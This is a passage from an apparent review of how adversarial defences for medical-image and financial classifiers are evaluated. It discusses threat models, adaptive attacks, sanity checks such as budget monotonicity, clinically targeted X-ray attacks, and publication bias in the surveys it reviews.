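Ghamizi and colleagues consider only two of the seven defences strong, both forms of adversarial training. Those they consider weak or already broken include the only denoiser and the only detector in the sample. Fourteen papers used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but ran them for few steps and with small perturbation budgets. Every paper used a single dataset, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model.

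Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, cover a wider range of scans, with publications up to September 2024. In their introduction, they say that a small fraction of defence research cleans the image, but they give no figure for that fraction or for adaptive tests. They also say that researchers' settings differ too much to compare defences easily. Their own benchmark covers only adversarial training.

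The survey describes a preprocessing defence ψ as the solution to

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[ L(f(\psi(x+\delta)), y) + \lambda \, L(f(\psi(x)), y) \big]$$

The first term penalises wrong diagnoses of attacked scans and the second, weighted by λ, wrong diagnoses of clean ones. But the survey defines δ as a change that fools the diagnostic model f by itself, so this formula describes a filter built to stop fixed attacks. For an adaptive attacker, the first term would have to use the worst δ for the filter and model together:

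$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(\psi(x+\delta)), y) + \lambda \, L(f(\psi(x)), y) \Big]$$

This is much harder to solve, because every change to the filter changes the worst attack.

### Stating who the attacker is

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of evaluation guidelines, explains why ordinary testing is not enough. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for those inputs. A few hundred scans can give a fair estimate of average accuracy but cannot establish the worst case, so a published accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

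A developer should begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, critics can't show that the defence fails, because the developer can reply that the attack was unfair. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If a developer claims protection up to ε = 4/255, an attack at 8/255 is worth knowing about but doesn't disprove the claim.

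Under the guidelines, developers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't discover it through queries, such as random noise drawn afresh for every scan. A bank's fraud model is a poor candidate because replacing a leaked model means training a new one, and an attacker with enough queries can build a copy. The organisers of the bank-transaction tournament nevertheless recommended hiding theirs.

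Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers to stop citing their paper to support such tests. Rejecting these tests seems right for a claim about security, though a bank might still want to know how well a filter works against criminals who are unaware of it.

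NIST, the US standards agency, also wants adaptive tests. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. Its definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of any defences, unlike the definition many medical studies use. NIST also describes attackers who know how a system turns raw data into features but don't know the model itself, and it considers this kind of attacker relevant to finance and healthcare.

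NIST writes that the field has a history of defences that pass weak tests and then fail against stronger attacks. It considers adversarial training, certified defences and formal verification the most promising approaches, and does not include compression, denoising or statistical detectors among them. Randomised smoothing, its example of a certified defence, examines a model's predictions under noise, much as MedRDF does.

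### Checking that the attack worked

A defence can look strong because the attack was faulty, and the guidelines include several simple checks for this. An attacker with more freedom can still do everything a more restricted one can, so the attack's success rate should never fall when the attacker gets a larger perturbation budget, more steps or more knowledge of the model. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey, so no defence can then do better than guessing.

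The chest X-ray experiments of Ghamizi and colleagues fail two of these checks. First, accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when the team raised the PGD budget from 0.5/255. They suspected that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. Second, the most probable diagnosis from a model trained on three public X-ray collections was correct for 4.78% of images attacked with its own gradients, but for at most 2.53% of images attacked using other models. The white-box result therefore overstates that model's robustness, since attacks made with less knowledge of the model were more effective.

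Another check is to double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. For random defences, they suggest fixing the randomness first, because an attack that still fails is probably broken.

The guidelines also warn against using several attacks that are nearly the same. FGSM was never meant to be a strong test, and BIM differs from PGD mainly in its starting point. A medical study that reports results for FGSM, BIM and PGD has therefore come closer to testing one attack at two strengths than three separate attacks. The guidelines recommend including at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one prepared on a similar model, since either may work when a defence hides the gradient.

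Evaluators should count an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30% of scans, but on different scans. Reporting the attacks separately would show 70% accuracy against each, but an attacker who tried both would reduce accuracy to 40%.

Developers should also report accuracy on clean inputs. If attacks are rare, even a small loss of that accuracy may do more harm than the attacks would. Under the guidelines, developers of a detector should report a curve showing its detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so that a hospital can look up how well it performs at the false-alarm rate the hospital would accept. Developers should also release code and trained models. When researchers re-tested a group of defences from a 2018 conference, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

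Carlini and colleagues insist that nobody should follow their list mechanically. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't. Five years after the list was published, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested an ensemble and found only very slight robustness. It still described poor testing methods as the main problem with research on defences.

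### Deciding what counts as a wrong diagnosis

General guidelines don't cover everything that matters in a hospital. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that one X-ray can show several diseases, that radiologists disagree about the correct labels, and that some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, confusing two diseases that have the same treatment may not matter much.

They therefore checked both the model's single most probable disease and its three most probable diseases against the correct ones, using PGD at ε = 1/255 on one public set of X-rays. A model trained on images from the same source did best on the single disease, with 13.8% correct, while one trained on CheXpert scored 1.6%. On the top three, a model trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, scored 34.9%, compared with 21.4% for the same-source model and 6.3% for the CheXpert model. A hospital could reasonably choose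 a different model depending on which measure it used.

The team then aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur with the patient's real one, because those errors are likely to be the most dangerous. The best model's score on the single disease fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. The ordinary attack was neither the most harmful nor the most effective. Future tests of filters or detectors for X-rays should probably include this version of the attack.

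### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

A reader who comes across a claim such as "95% of attacks detected" can check most of this with a few questions:

1. Who is the attacker? The paper should say what the attacker knows and can change. For a loan application, that means a list of the fields an applicant can edit and the rules the altered record has to obey.
2. Did the attack target the defence? If it targeted only the classifier, the figure is a best case. If the developers did adapt the attack, check that it improved with more steps and a larger budget. GraphRectify's results are hard to interpret for this reason.
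3. What did the researchers leave out of the test set? Leaving out failed attacks, as Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did, can raise the detection rate.
4. What was the false-alarm rate? Neither an AUC nor an overall accuracy answers this.
5. How well does the system work when nobody attacks it? For a filter, this means accuracy on clean scans that have passed through it.

The second question matters most, because a fixed attack reveals almost nothing about how the defence would do against an adaptive one.

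### What the reviews cannot show

A review can include only what researchers have written up. If 20 teams try a useless filter and each has a 5% chance of getting an impressive result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If only the lucky teams publish, a reviewer will find only successes. Reviews of attacks have the same problem. All 53 papers in the tabular review present a new attack, and a team whose attack failed would have had trouble publishing it.

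Dyrmishi and colleagues also excluded papers that were mainly about defences. Their count of 19 out of 53 therefore shows only how often researchers who propose attacks try them on a defence. No review discussed here measures how often researchers who propose defences for medicine or finance test them properly. The two reviews with counts are also not fully independent, since Ghamizi and Cordy worked on both.

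A reviewer also can't average the results. Ma and colleagues attacked chest X-rays with a budget of 1/255, while Rao and colleagues used 0.3 in their ensemble test, about 76 times as much. Detection rates from these tests don't measure the same thing, and their mean would mostly reflect which budgets were used most often.

Studies that re-test defences also have a selection problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports attacks on 13 defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. That selection is sensible for teaching people how to attack defences, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for defences in general, let alone for those built for hospitals or banks.

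Such re-tests are also rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-examining earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones. Most unrefuted defences have probably never been tested by an outside attacker.
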